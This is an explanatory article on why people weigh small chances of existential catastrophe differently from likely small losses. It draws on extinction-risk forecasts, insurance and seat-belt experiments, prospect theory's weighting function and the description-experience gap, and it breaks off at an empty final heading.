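# Why people weigh small chances of existential catastrophe differently from likely but trivial events

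## What is being compared when a likely trifle is set beside a small chance of extinction?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People often prepare for a likely nuisance but not for a small chance of disaster. At other times a remote danger frightens them far more than its probability warrants. Psychologists and economists study why people weigh risks so unevenly, and philosophers ask when they are right to do so.

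Suppose a person has a 99% chance of losing £10, and humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going extinct. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives £9.90 and, with about 8 billion people alive, roughly 8 million deaths. Pounds and deaths are different units, but even valuing a life at only £1 makes the extinction risk about 800,000 times worse. This calculation leaves out the future people who would never exist if humanity died out now.

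Four terms describe what went into that sum. The *probability* is how likely the event is. The *stakes* are how much better or worse things go if the possibility turns out to be real. The *expected loss* is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, which was £9.90 in the case of the money. A *decision weight* is how much a probability influences somebody's choice, and it can differ from the probability itself. Suppose a man pays £1 to be rid of a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £100. His expected loss was only 10p, so if he values each pound equally, he has treated that chance as though it were 1 in 100.

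The comparison also depends on whose losses count. Losing £10 affects one person, while extinction affects everybody. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish their own death from the death of the species, since both end that person's life. Such a person would ignore the 8 million deaths and count only their own 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. That is still much worse than losing £10, but people take that kind of risk for a hobby. Some of the apparent neglect of extinction may therefore come from people counting only themselves and those close to them, rather than from an error about probability.

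Risk analysts favour expected loss partly because it measures the average loss from a risk. Someone who faced the £10 gamble a thousand times would lose close to £9,900. Expected loss also puts very different hazards on one scale. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country with one that has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year. Sandman argues that people will probably tolerate the scattered deaths but certainly not the threat to the neighbourhood.

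Whether people are wrong to react so differently is disputed. The appeal to averages is weaker for extinction because it can happen only once, so the losses can't even out over repeated cases. Some decision theorists accept multiplying probability by loss at ordinary odds but reject it when the probabilities are tiny. Expected loss is still the natural starting point, since anyone who departs from it has to say which part of the calculation they are changing.

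### A probability needs a period

The opening comparison didn't say what period the 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction covers, and the risk depends heavily on that period. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 every year, it comes to about 9.5% over a century. If it is 1 in 1,000 for the whole century, the yearly chance is about 1 in 100,000.

The conversion is short. If the chance of the event in each period is *p*, the chance of getting through one period is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* periods in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains:

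1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 6. If the risk is the same every year, that equals a yearly risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18%. The same danger sounds like Russian roulette when stated per century and negligible when stated per year. Ten such centuries in a row would leave humanity about a 16% chance of surviving.

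All this assumes that the risk stays constant, and it may not. If all of Ord's 1 in 6 fell within a single decade, the risk during that decade would be 1.8% a year, ten times the century's average. Forecasters expect some risks to be uneven. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range predictions) put the chance that AI causes extinction at 0.38% by 2100 and at 0.0001% by 2030, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Spreading the 0.38% evenly over the years would have given about 0.04% by 2030, some 400 times the median forecast, so the superforecasters evidently expected nearly all of the danger to come later in the century.

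People also tend to quote yearly figures without their context. Sandman traces a case from 2016, when *The Atlantic* reported that the average person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The claim came from a report by the Global Priorities Project, which had taken a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. That figure is startling beside the yearly chance of dying on the road, which is about 0.01%. But Stern had assumed the 0.1% for a modelling exercise about how to count future generations, and had never estimated the risk of extinction. The project published a correction and the magazine amended its article.

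### How small are existential risks thought to be?

The chance that natural hazards will cause human extinction is very small, and the evidence for this is fairly good. There are no past human extinctions to count, so Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly risk from natural causes had been as high as 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been roughly one in a million, so they treat a risk above that level as all but ruled out. Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, they conclude that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01% a century. That tighter figure deserves less confidence, because a species facing exactly that risk would still have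 had about a one in ten chance of lasting 2 million years.

Survivorship could bias these bounds, since nobody would be around to date the fossils if humans had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. If that ability arises through a single unlikely step, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, because under a high extinction rate the few species that developed it would mostly have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. Their argument fails only if science takes close to a fixed 200,000 years to appear, which they find implausible.

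*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a different objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum. Early humans did not depend on power grids and global food trade, so their survival is an imperfect guide to how a modern civilisation would cope with the same eruption or impact. Even so, the individual hazards look unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century, and many such impacts would leave survivors.

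Human-made hazards have no comparable track record. Two hundred thousand years without a nuclear war don't show that one is unlikely, because nuclear weapons didn't exist for nearly all of that time. Estimates must therefore rest on models and judgement, so they vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of engineered pathogens. One pair of specialists called the chance that such a pathogen would be the main cause of human extinction extremely low, while Ord put the risk at 1 in 30 for the century.

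The 2022 tournament remains the most systematic attempt to estimate the probabilities of several of these hazards at once. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months exchanging arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The table compares the superforecasters' medians, as Hadshar gives them, with Ord's older figures.

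| Source of risk | Superforecasters (2022): extinction by 2100 | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 1% | about 17% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, while Ord also included disasters that leave people alive with no prospect of recovery. But this is unlikely to explain why the estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of more than 300. Natural causes rank low in both columns. The superforecasters thought AI nearly 90 times as likely to end humanity by 2100 as natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes.

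The same forecasts show that a catastrophe can be much more likely than extinction. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, which is over 50 times their figure for nuclear extinction. For AI, the catastrophe figure was 2.13%, less than six times the extinction figure. They therefore thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction. Anyone comparing published risks needs to check which of the two outcomes a number refers to, and this is a constant problem with AI. People in the industry trade estimates of "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction while others mean something broader.

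### Many estimates for AI are not small

A 1 in 1,000 chance would be near the bottom of the range that people who study AI have given. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report. Headlines reported a 5% chance of extinction, and *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, disputed that reading. Yet under any wording where more than half of respondents said 10% or higher, the median answer was at least 10%, twice the headline figure, so the estimate is rough.

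*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected from a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They concern a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so they are not estimates of extinction risk. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figure rises to 10%, compared with 15% for such a catastrophe from any cause.

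That survey includes forecasts for a version of the opening comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median chance of the catastrophe by the same date was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. If the smaller event kills exactly 50 people, its expected toll is 31 deaths. If the catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of today's population, its expected toll is 8 million deaths even with slow progress.

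Some critics think these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy at all, and informed people disagree widely about them. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views of AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Argument does not seem to close such gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament left superforecasters and experts roughly where they had started, despite incentives to persuade. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the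 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those were short-range questions, and accuracy on them may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100.

### Two opposite errors

People can neglect a real danger or overreact to a remote one. Sandman thinks both errors occur because people find it hard to keep two thoughts in mind, that an outcome is awful, which is a reason to take precautions, and that it is unlikely, which is a reason not to worry. If the danger upsets them, they focus on how bad it would be. Otherwise, they focus on how unlikely it is.

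Telling these errors apart requires an estimate of the actual probability. Someone who lies awake worrying about a giant asteroid is probably overreacting, because such impacts are so rare. Someone who dismisses AI as a one-in-a-million risk may be underestimating the probability rather than neglecting a small one, since most of the experts in these surveys think it is much higher.

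## Do people guard against likely small losses more than unlikely large ones?

In the laboratory experiments in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977), people bought more insurance against small, fairly likely losses than against large, unlikely ones. The experimenters set the probabilities, so nobody had to guess whether a danger was really remote. The result was surprising because insurance is most useful against rare, ruinous losses, which these people tended to leave uninsured. Several later experiments found the reverse, so the details of the original ones matter.

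### The urns and the farm

*To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) describes one of the 1977 tasks, which used imaginary urns, each holding 1,000 red and blue balls. Players who drew a blue ball lost points unless they had already paid one point for insurance. The first urn held one blue ball, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. The sixth held 250, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. The expected loss in every urn was one point, the same as the premium. A player who cared only about the average result had no reason to insure one urn rather than another, and a cautious player would have insured against the 1,000-point loss first. Most players preferred to insure the urns where a loss was likely and small.

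The urn players had nothing real at stake, so the researchers also ran a computerised farming game, described in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977). It lasted five hours, and players' earnings in the game determined their pay. In each year of the game, they chose crops and fertilisers and decided whether to insure against natural hazards. The table shows how many insured against each of the five hazards, as reported in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978).

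| Chance of the hazard | Loss if it happened | Share of players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

The expected loss was $495 in every row and the premium was $500. Only a third of players insured against the largest loss, which would have cost them the whole farm, while nearly three-quarters insured against losing $1,980. Most of the difference comes from the top and bottom rows, since the share who insured hardly changed as the chance of loss rose from 1% to 10%.

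### Why leave the farm uninsured?

Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations. Both conflict with the traditional economic account of insurance, in which people pay to avoid rare losses they could not bear.

One explanation is that people's utility function is convex over losses, so each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root. Losing 1,000 points then hurts only about 32 times as much as losing one point. Weighted by probability, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss counts for 0.03 times the pain of paying a one-point premium, while a 1 in 4 chance of losing 4 points counts for 0.5 times. This makes insurance less attractive against the rare loss, as the experiments found. But such a person would turn down both policies, since paying the premium hurts more than either risk. Convexity therefore can't explain why 73% of the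 farmers paid slightly more than the expected loss to insure against the likeliest hazard.

The other explanation is threshold neglect, in which people treat any probability below some level as zero. If that level differs from person to person, more people will insure as the probability rises. When researchers asked about their decisions, participants said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards, which fits this explanation. Kunreuther and Slovic found this attitude understandable, because people have only a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not function if they worried about everything.

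Participants also tended to think of insurance as an investment, and a policy against a likely loss pays out more often. Someone who buys insurance hoping for a payout might make the same choices as the farmers without ignoring any probability.

### Later experiments found the opposite

Theil reviews several attempts to repeat the urn result. Hershey and Schoemaker (1980) offered similar choices but stated the losses in money instead of points, and their results contrasted sharply with those of 1977. Loubergé and Outreville (1994) tested whether grouping the original questions and ordering them by probability had affected the answers. When they asked the questions singly and in mixed order, people preferred to insure against the unlikely large losses. When they grouped the questions, between 40% and 60% of people insured against each loss, with no clear trend.

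Theil then described each probability to 118 students in Vienna as an average number of losses per thousand, instead of using urns. He grouped the questions, as in the original. This time 59.8% wanted insurance against a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000, and the share fell with each increase in probability, to 28.2% for a 25% chance of losing 400. In the farming game, 73% had insured at the same 25% probability. The share still fell as the probability rose when Theil priced the insurance below or above the expected loss.

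Theil pooled 491 people's choices from three of the studies and concluded that the 1977 preference was an "artefact" of unusual ways of presenting probabilities and losses. This conclusion is a little too strong. The pooled studies also differed in country, language and decade, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of presentation. People playing the farming game also showed the 1977 preference, even though its losses were stated in dollars.

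An experiment with real losses, published in 2009, also found the opposite pattern. Participants earned money in a general-knowledge quiz ($60 for all but one of them), then risked it on draws of coloured balls. They chose whether to insure in each of 18 gambles, knowing that one, picked at random at the end, would count. For the same expected loss and the same mark-up on the premium, they bought more insurance when the loss was less likely. This seriously challenges the urn result, because the urn players lost nothing by answering carelessly.

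But nobody in that experiment could lose more than $60, and they had only just earned it. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) argued that in research on insurance, thought experiments about large sums can be more instructive than real experiments with tiny ones. The farming game fell between the two, with real pay but imaginary ruin, and its players neglected the unlikely loss. So using real money doesn't by itself determine which kind of loss people guard against more.

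### Some people pay nothing and others pay far too much

Whether someone buys insurance shows little about how much a risk worries them. In *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites*, McClelland, Schulze and colleagues (1987) had students bid for insurance instead. Superfund is the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The researchers wanted to know why people living near the sites responded so differently from what official risk estimates would suggest.

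Eight students at a time watched an experimenter fill a bag with 100 red and white chips. A white chip would earn everyone $1, and a red chip would cost anyone without insurance $4. The four highest bidders received insurance, and each paid the fifth-highest bid. Since winners' own bids did not set the price, students had no reason to bid less than the insurance was worth to them.

When the chance of a red chip was 20% or more, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, the expected loss was 4 cents and the average bid was about two and a half times that amount. More than a quarter of the bids at 1% were zero, and the rest averaged over three times the expected loss.

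McClelland and colleagues think that people first decide whether a risk is worth considering, and bid nothing if they decide it isn't. The others start from the full $4 and adjust downwards because the loss may not happen, but they don't adjust far enough. The researchers estimate that the average person who bids anything covers 97.7% of the distance between the full loss and the expected loss. The shortfall hardly matters at high probabilities. At a 40% chance of loss, it raises the bid about 6 cents above the expected loss of $1.60, but at 1% it raises the bid 9 cents above an expected loss of only 4 cents.

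People were still split when the loss was larger and they had long experience. With a 1% chance of losing $40, the most common bid for insurance was about $1 and the next most common was zero. Over more than 100 draws, people who kept buying insurance spent around $100 to avoid an expected loss of $40, and they often went broke. Those who always bid zero typically lost $40 once and came out far ahead. Ignoring the risk was the better policy here, but only because people could keep playing after losing $40.

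People could also move from one group to the other. In the $4 sessions, the experimenters secretly controlled the draws, and the share of students bidding more than zero rose from 60% to 80% over ten rounds at 1% in which no red chip appeared. McClelland and colleagues attributed this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a red chip was becoming due. But in the $40 sessions, long runs of white chips gradually lowered bids.

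These experiments kept the loss fixed while changing its probability, so they don't directly test the 1977 finding, but they suggest why attempts to replicate it disagree. People who have dismissed the risk find a fair price too high, while others find it a bargain. Studies that offer insurance at that price therefore mostly measure how many people have dismissed the risk, and the wording or order of the questions may be enough to change that number. More recently, *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found the same division in an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

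### Floods, bicycles and seat belts

Outside the laboratory, people often don't insure against rare disasters. American homeowners bought little flood insurance in the 1970s, even when subsidies covered 90% of the premium. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites a government estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance.

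Low sales don't prove that people ignored the probability, though, since some may not have known they could buy insurance. When Kunreuther, Slovic and their collaborators surveyed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas, many knew nothing about the insurance on offer or were misinformed about it. Many also had little idea how likely a flood was.

Others may expect the government to help them after a disaster, though most of the homeowners in that survey expected no federal aid, according to *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985). But *Natural hazard insurance demand*, a review of later research, cites studies in which government relief reduced purchases of flood insurance, and one with contrary results. *Flood insurance is a driver of population growth in European floodplains* notes evidence that people tend to overestimate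 the probability of a flood and underestimate the damage. If so, some homeowners go without insurance for reasons other than rounding the probability down to zero.

Browne, Knoller and Richter (2015) made a better comparison in *Behavioral bias and the demand for bicycle and flood insurance*. They studied customers of a single insurer who could add cover for bicycle theft or floods to their home insurance. Many more added the theft cover, and differences in expected loss did not account for the preference. This is the closest field evidence to the 1977 pattern, although it depends on estimating each household's risk correctly, since a cyclist whose home is unlikely to flood has good reason to insure only the bicycle.

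Seat belts are a useful case because they offer no payout, so nobody can treat them as an investment. Motorists weigh a certain, trivial inconvenience against a remote chance of death. In the United States in the mid-1980s, fewer than 20% of motorists wore seat belts, despite expensive advertising campaigns. Slovic and colleagues' paper on seat belts had estimated that only about 1 in 3.5 million trips by car or truck ended in a death, and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip without a belt made wearing one seem like wasted effort.

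The danger of a single car trip is easy to dismiss, but a typical American would make about 40,000 trips over 50 years and face about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. Safety officials are responsible for millions of trips, so their view is closer to this cumulative one. Other beliefs also discouraged people from wearing seat belts. Between 75% and 90% of drivers in various countries considered themselves better than average, and some people doubted that belts were fully effective.

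### Stretching the horizon

If people ignore a risk because its probability falls below their threshold, stating the probability over a longer period might bring it above the threshold. A 1% yearly chance of a flood is the same as a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years, the length of a typical mortgage.

Slovic and colleagues showed 79 people, mostly students, the risks of driving without a seat belt, either on a single trip or over a lifetime. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often as a result, while only about 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures expected any change. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group. We can't tell whether the figures caused these differences, because the researchers also told the lifetime group that wearing belts was quite important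 and the single-trip group that it was unnecessary. Later studies suggested that television and radio messages about lifetime risk could increase actual seat belt use.

Chaudhry and colleagues ran a much stronger test, in six online experiments with more than a thousand people in each. In the first, participants repeatedly chose between paying 45 cents and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. One participant in every hundred played for real money. Some saw the risk described as 1% per round, and others as 26% over 30 rounds. At the start, about 58% of those shown the 1% figure chose to pay, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those shown the 26% figure. When the researchers presented the choice as flood insurance, the difference was 15 points in one experiment and 12.5 in another. The difference did not fade over 15 rounds, although people could see for themselves that floods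 were rare.

The effect was weaker among people from flood-prone counties in the United States, where the longer horizon raised purchases by only about 6 points. About 72% of them already bought insurance when they saw the yearly figure, which left fewer people to persuade. The effect also disappeared in the round after a simulated flood.

Extending the period beyond five years had little further effect. In the fifth experiment, participants saw the same 1% yearly risk stated over 5, 10, 30 or 200 years, so the stated chance ranged from about 5% to 87%. Each version raised initial purchases by 14 to 17 points compared with the one-year figure, with no detectable difference among them. Threshold neglect could explain this, if 5% was already enough to make people take the flood seriously. But people may also have discounted the larger numbers because they covered such long periods. The sixth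 experiment supports this second explanation, since people responded less to the size of a probability when it covered a longer period.

It is less clear whether the remedy improves decisions. The 26% figure covered 30 rounds, while the 45-cent price covered only one. Thirty payments would cost $13.50, exactly the expected loss over 30 rounds. Someone who compares a long-run risk with a short-run price will find insurance more attractive than it is. Chaudhry and colleagues partly checked for this distortion by showing some people both the one-year and the 30-year probabilities. Across all rounds, this group bought insurance about 3 percentage points more often than people who saw only the one-year figure and 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. The longer horizon therefore seems to have both informed people and skewed some of their choices.

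Estimates of extinction risk usually cover most of a century already. If the fifth experiment's result applies to them, quoting the risk over a thousand years would do little to increase concern.

### From lost money to extinction

The evidence doesn't show that people generally guard against likely small losses and neglect unlikely large ones. The 1977 experiments found that pattern, and the study of bicycle and flood insurance found it with caveats, but several experiments with students found the opposite. There is better evidence that some people ignore unlikely risks and others overpay to eliminate them. That doesn't describe everyone either, since 63% of participants in a hurricane insurance experiment reported in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* behaved consistently with standard economic theory.

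The probabilities in these experiments are at least relevant to existential risk. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, lies between the two smallest probabilities in the farming game. Their estimate for extinction from natural causes, 0.0043%, is far below the game's smallest probability.

The losses are much harder to compare. Insurance leaves the probability of a disaster unchanged and pays the victims afterwards, which is impossible if no one survives. Measures against extinction have to make it less likely, so they are more like wearing a seat belt than buying insurance. They also protect everyone at once. A homeowner who pays for flood cover gets the full benefit, but someone who pays to reduce the risk of a pandemic gets only a tiny share of the benefit and may leave the expense to others. Even a person who takes the probability seriously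 might refuse to contribute for that reason.

Laboratory subjects also know the exact odds, while estimates of existential risk are vague and disputed. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* suggests that vague odds make a risk harder to dismiss. Fewer people refused to pay anything when the probabilities were ambiguous than when they were exact, and the rest offered more.

There is some evidence that the split extends beyond money. McClelland and colleagues surveyed people living near a hazardous waste site in Monterey Park, California, where the feared outcomes included cancer. The residents' beliefs about the risk formed two clusters much like the insurance bids, with some people seeing little or no danger and others a great deal. Students who bid $1 to insure against an expected loss of 40 cents had overpaid, but the researchers could not say whether the worried residents were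 overestimating their risk, because nobody knew for certain how dangerous the site was.

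## Why is a small probability sometimes exaggerated and sometimes treated as zero?

The best-known account of how people respond to stated odds is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It implies that people worry too much about rare disasters. That fits the students who overpaid to insure against a 1% risk, but not the ones who bid nothing. Later research suggests that people's responses depend largely on whether they read the odds of a hazard or learn about it from experience.

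### The weighting function

In prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave this formula for the weight of a single possible loss with probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

The number δ (delta) determines how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If δ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. To estimate δ, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students each spend three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and certain gains or losses. The median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69.

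For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.042 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which raised to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. The weight is therefore 0.042 / 1.051, or about 4%. The denominator is the same for a 99% chance, so its weight is 0.993 / 1.051, or about 94.5%.

| Chance of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
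| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 94.5% | 0.95 |

These weights describe people's choices rather than their beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman explain the pattern by proposing that people are most sensitive to changes in probability near impossibility and near certainty. In their formula, a rise from 0% to 10% adds 17 points of weight, while a rise from 30% to 40% adds about 6.

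The formula slightly shrinks a 99% chance of losing £10 and multiplies a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction by more than eight, which is the opposite of threshold neglect. It also mispredicts choices in the farming game. Under the 1992 estimates for both the weights and the value of money, the 0.2% chance of losing the farm should have counted for about three times as much as the premium, and the 25% chance of losing $1,980 for slightly less than the premium. Yet far more players insured against the $1,980 loss.

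The students' choices followed the theory. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss was $4. For a 99% chance of losing $400, the median answer was a certain loss of $380, which is less than the expected loss of $396. These students received a flat fee whatever they answered, but Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income. Those students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value, which is good evidence that large stakes don't remove the effect, at least for gains.

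The size of the effect also depends on what the gamble is about. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) gave some students a choice between paying a fixed sum and risking a larger loss of money. They gave others a choice with the same odds and amounts, but described it as insuring their luggage. When the probability of loss was high, students chose to pay the fixed sum in 17% of choices about money and 60% of choices about luggage. The weighting function fitted to the luggage choices exaggerated moderately large probabilities as well as small ones. Kusev and colleagues found evidence that this happens because such losses come to mind easily, so people's memories affect their choices even when they are told the exact odds.

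### Very close to zero

Tversky and Kahneman thought their formula worked reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but they wrote that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". Johnson (2004) wrote in *Rediscovering Risk*, an overview of research on risk, that "all bets are off" near zero and one. The 8.4 in the table is therefore an extrapolation, as is any prediction the formula makes about extinction.

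People also differ in how they weigh small probabilities. Three of the 25 students mostly preferred to gamble when a loss was unlikely, the opposite of the general pattern. Johnson notes that researchers who estimate the weighting function separately for each person find some who underweight small probabilities. A group could therefore give a 1% risk an average weight of 4% even if hardly anyone in it gives the risk that weight.

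Few experiments have used probabilities anywhere near those of existential risks. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, point out that "rare" events in the laboratory usually have a probability of 5% or more. They gave 519 people a stock of points worth up to 70 cents. One group chose between an option with no risk of loss and one that paid more but had a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of losing every point. A slight majority chose the safe option. For the other group, the less risky option had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, and the riskier one had fifteen times that chance. A clear majority of this group chose the riskier option.

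The first group gave up the higher payoff to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk, so people didn't treat that probability as zero. But when both options carried some risk, a fifteen-fold difference between them seemed to matter little. Perfors and Van Dam repeated the experiment with probabilities ten times larger, which made the less risky option much better on average, and again found that most people in the second group chose the riskier one. That preference disappeared when people had to choose a rule for 2,000 rounds. The sums at stake were tiny, and people may be more careful with larger ones.

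If this carries over to existential risks, people may sort them into "a risk" and "no risk" and pay little attention to how they compare. Even the 1992 formula, applied well outside its range, would shrink the gap between the superforecasters' estimates for AI and natural causes from nearly 90-fold to about 21-fold. People who behaved like Perfors and Van Dam's second group might not distinguish the two risks at all.

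### Reading the odds or sampling them

Outside the laboratory, people rarely see the odds written down. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared reading about a gamble's odds with learning about them from experience. They gave 100 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each click produced an outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing which gamble to play for money.

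One problem resembles deciding whether to take precautions. Students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who had to learn by clicking. The pattern was similar when the rare outcome was good. Of those who read the odds, 48% chose a 10% chance of winning 32 points over a certain 3, compared with 20% of those who clicked. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction Hertwig and colleagues expected if people give rare events less weight when they learn from experience than when they read a description. Researchers call this the description–experience gap.

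Each problem had only 25 students in each group, so the size of the gap was uncertain. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 points, about a quarter of the original figure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and close to zero when both were gambles. Taking a precaution usually means accepting a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one, so the 20-point figure is probably the better guide here. In choices between a certain option and a gamble, the gap was also wider for rarer events.

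### What a small sample leaves out

Most of the gap comes from people sampling too few outcomes. Students in Hertwig and colleagues' study typically clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability would suggest. Among those facing a possible loss of 32 points, all 12 who saw that loss less often than expected gambled, compared with only six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

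If an event has a 1% chance of occurring on each draw, someone who draws 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never seeing it. Twenty was the median number of draws in Wulff and colleagues' data, but that total covered both options. Someone who split the draws evenly would miss a 1% event about 90% of the time. They would need 69 draws from the same option to have an even chance of seeing the event at least once.

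People who do see the rare event tend to overestimate its probability. About 17% of those who draw 20 times will see a 1% event exactly once, which makes it look like a 5% event. The samples are accurate on average, but hardly any individual sample is. Perfors and Van Dam give the example of motorcycling, which they say kills about 1 in 10,000 riders. Most people never know anyone who was killed, so in their experience the risk is zero, and the few who do will think it far higher than it is. This could divide people into those who ignore a risk and those who overreact to it, as happened in the insurance experiments, although those participants knew the odds.

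Small samples explain only part of the gap. Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 choices in which the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities, and a gap remained. People may also pay more attention to recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. But in the pooled data, recent draws had more influence only when people chose when to stop looking, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People don't choose how many years of history to observe, so recency may be a poor explanation of how they respond to slow-moving dangers.

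Klingebiel and Zhu also suggest that the gap arises partly because sampling a gamble and reading its description give people different information. People who sample know only some past frequencies, not the true probabilities, so they can't be as confident about which option is better. In two laboratory studies, the researchers found that people who choose from samples respond to this difference in confidence.

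Experiments clearly show that people who rely on experience often choose as if a rare event were less likely than it is, mainly because they have seen too little of it. The evidence does not show that experience also makes people discount the rare events they have seen. Wulff and colleagues reviewed analyses that tried to measure the weights people attach to the frequencies in their own samples, and 12 found that people underweighted rare events while 14 found that they overweighted them.

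### Extinction is a risk that nobody has sampled

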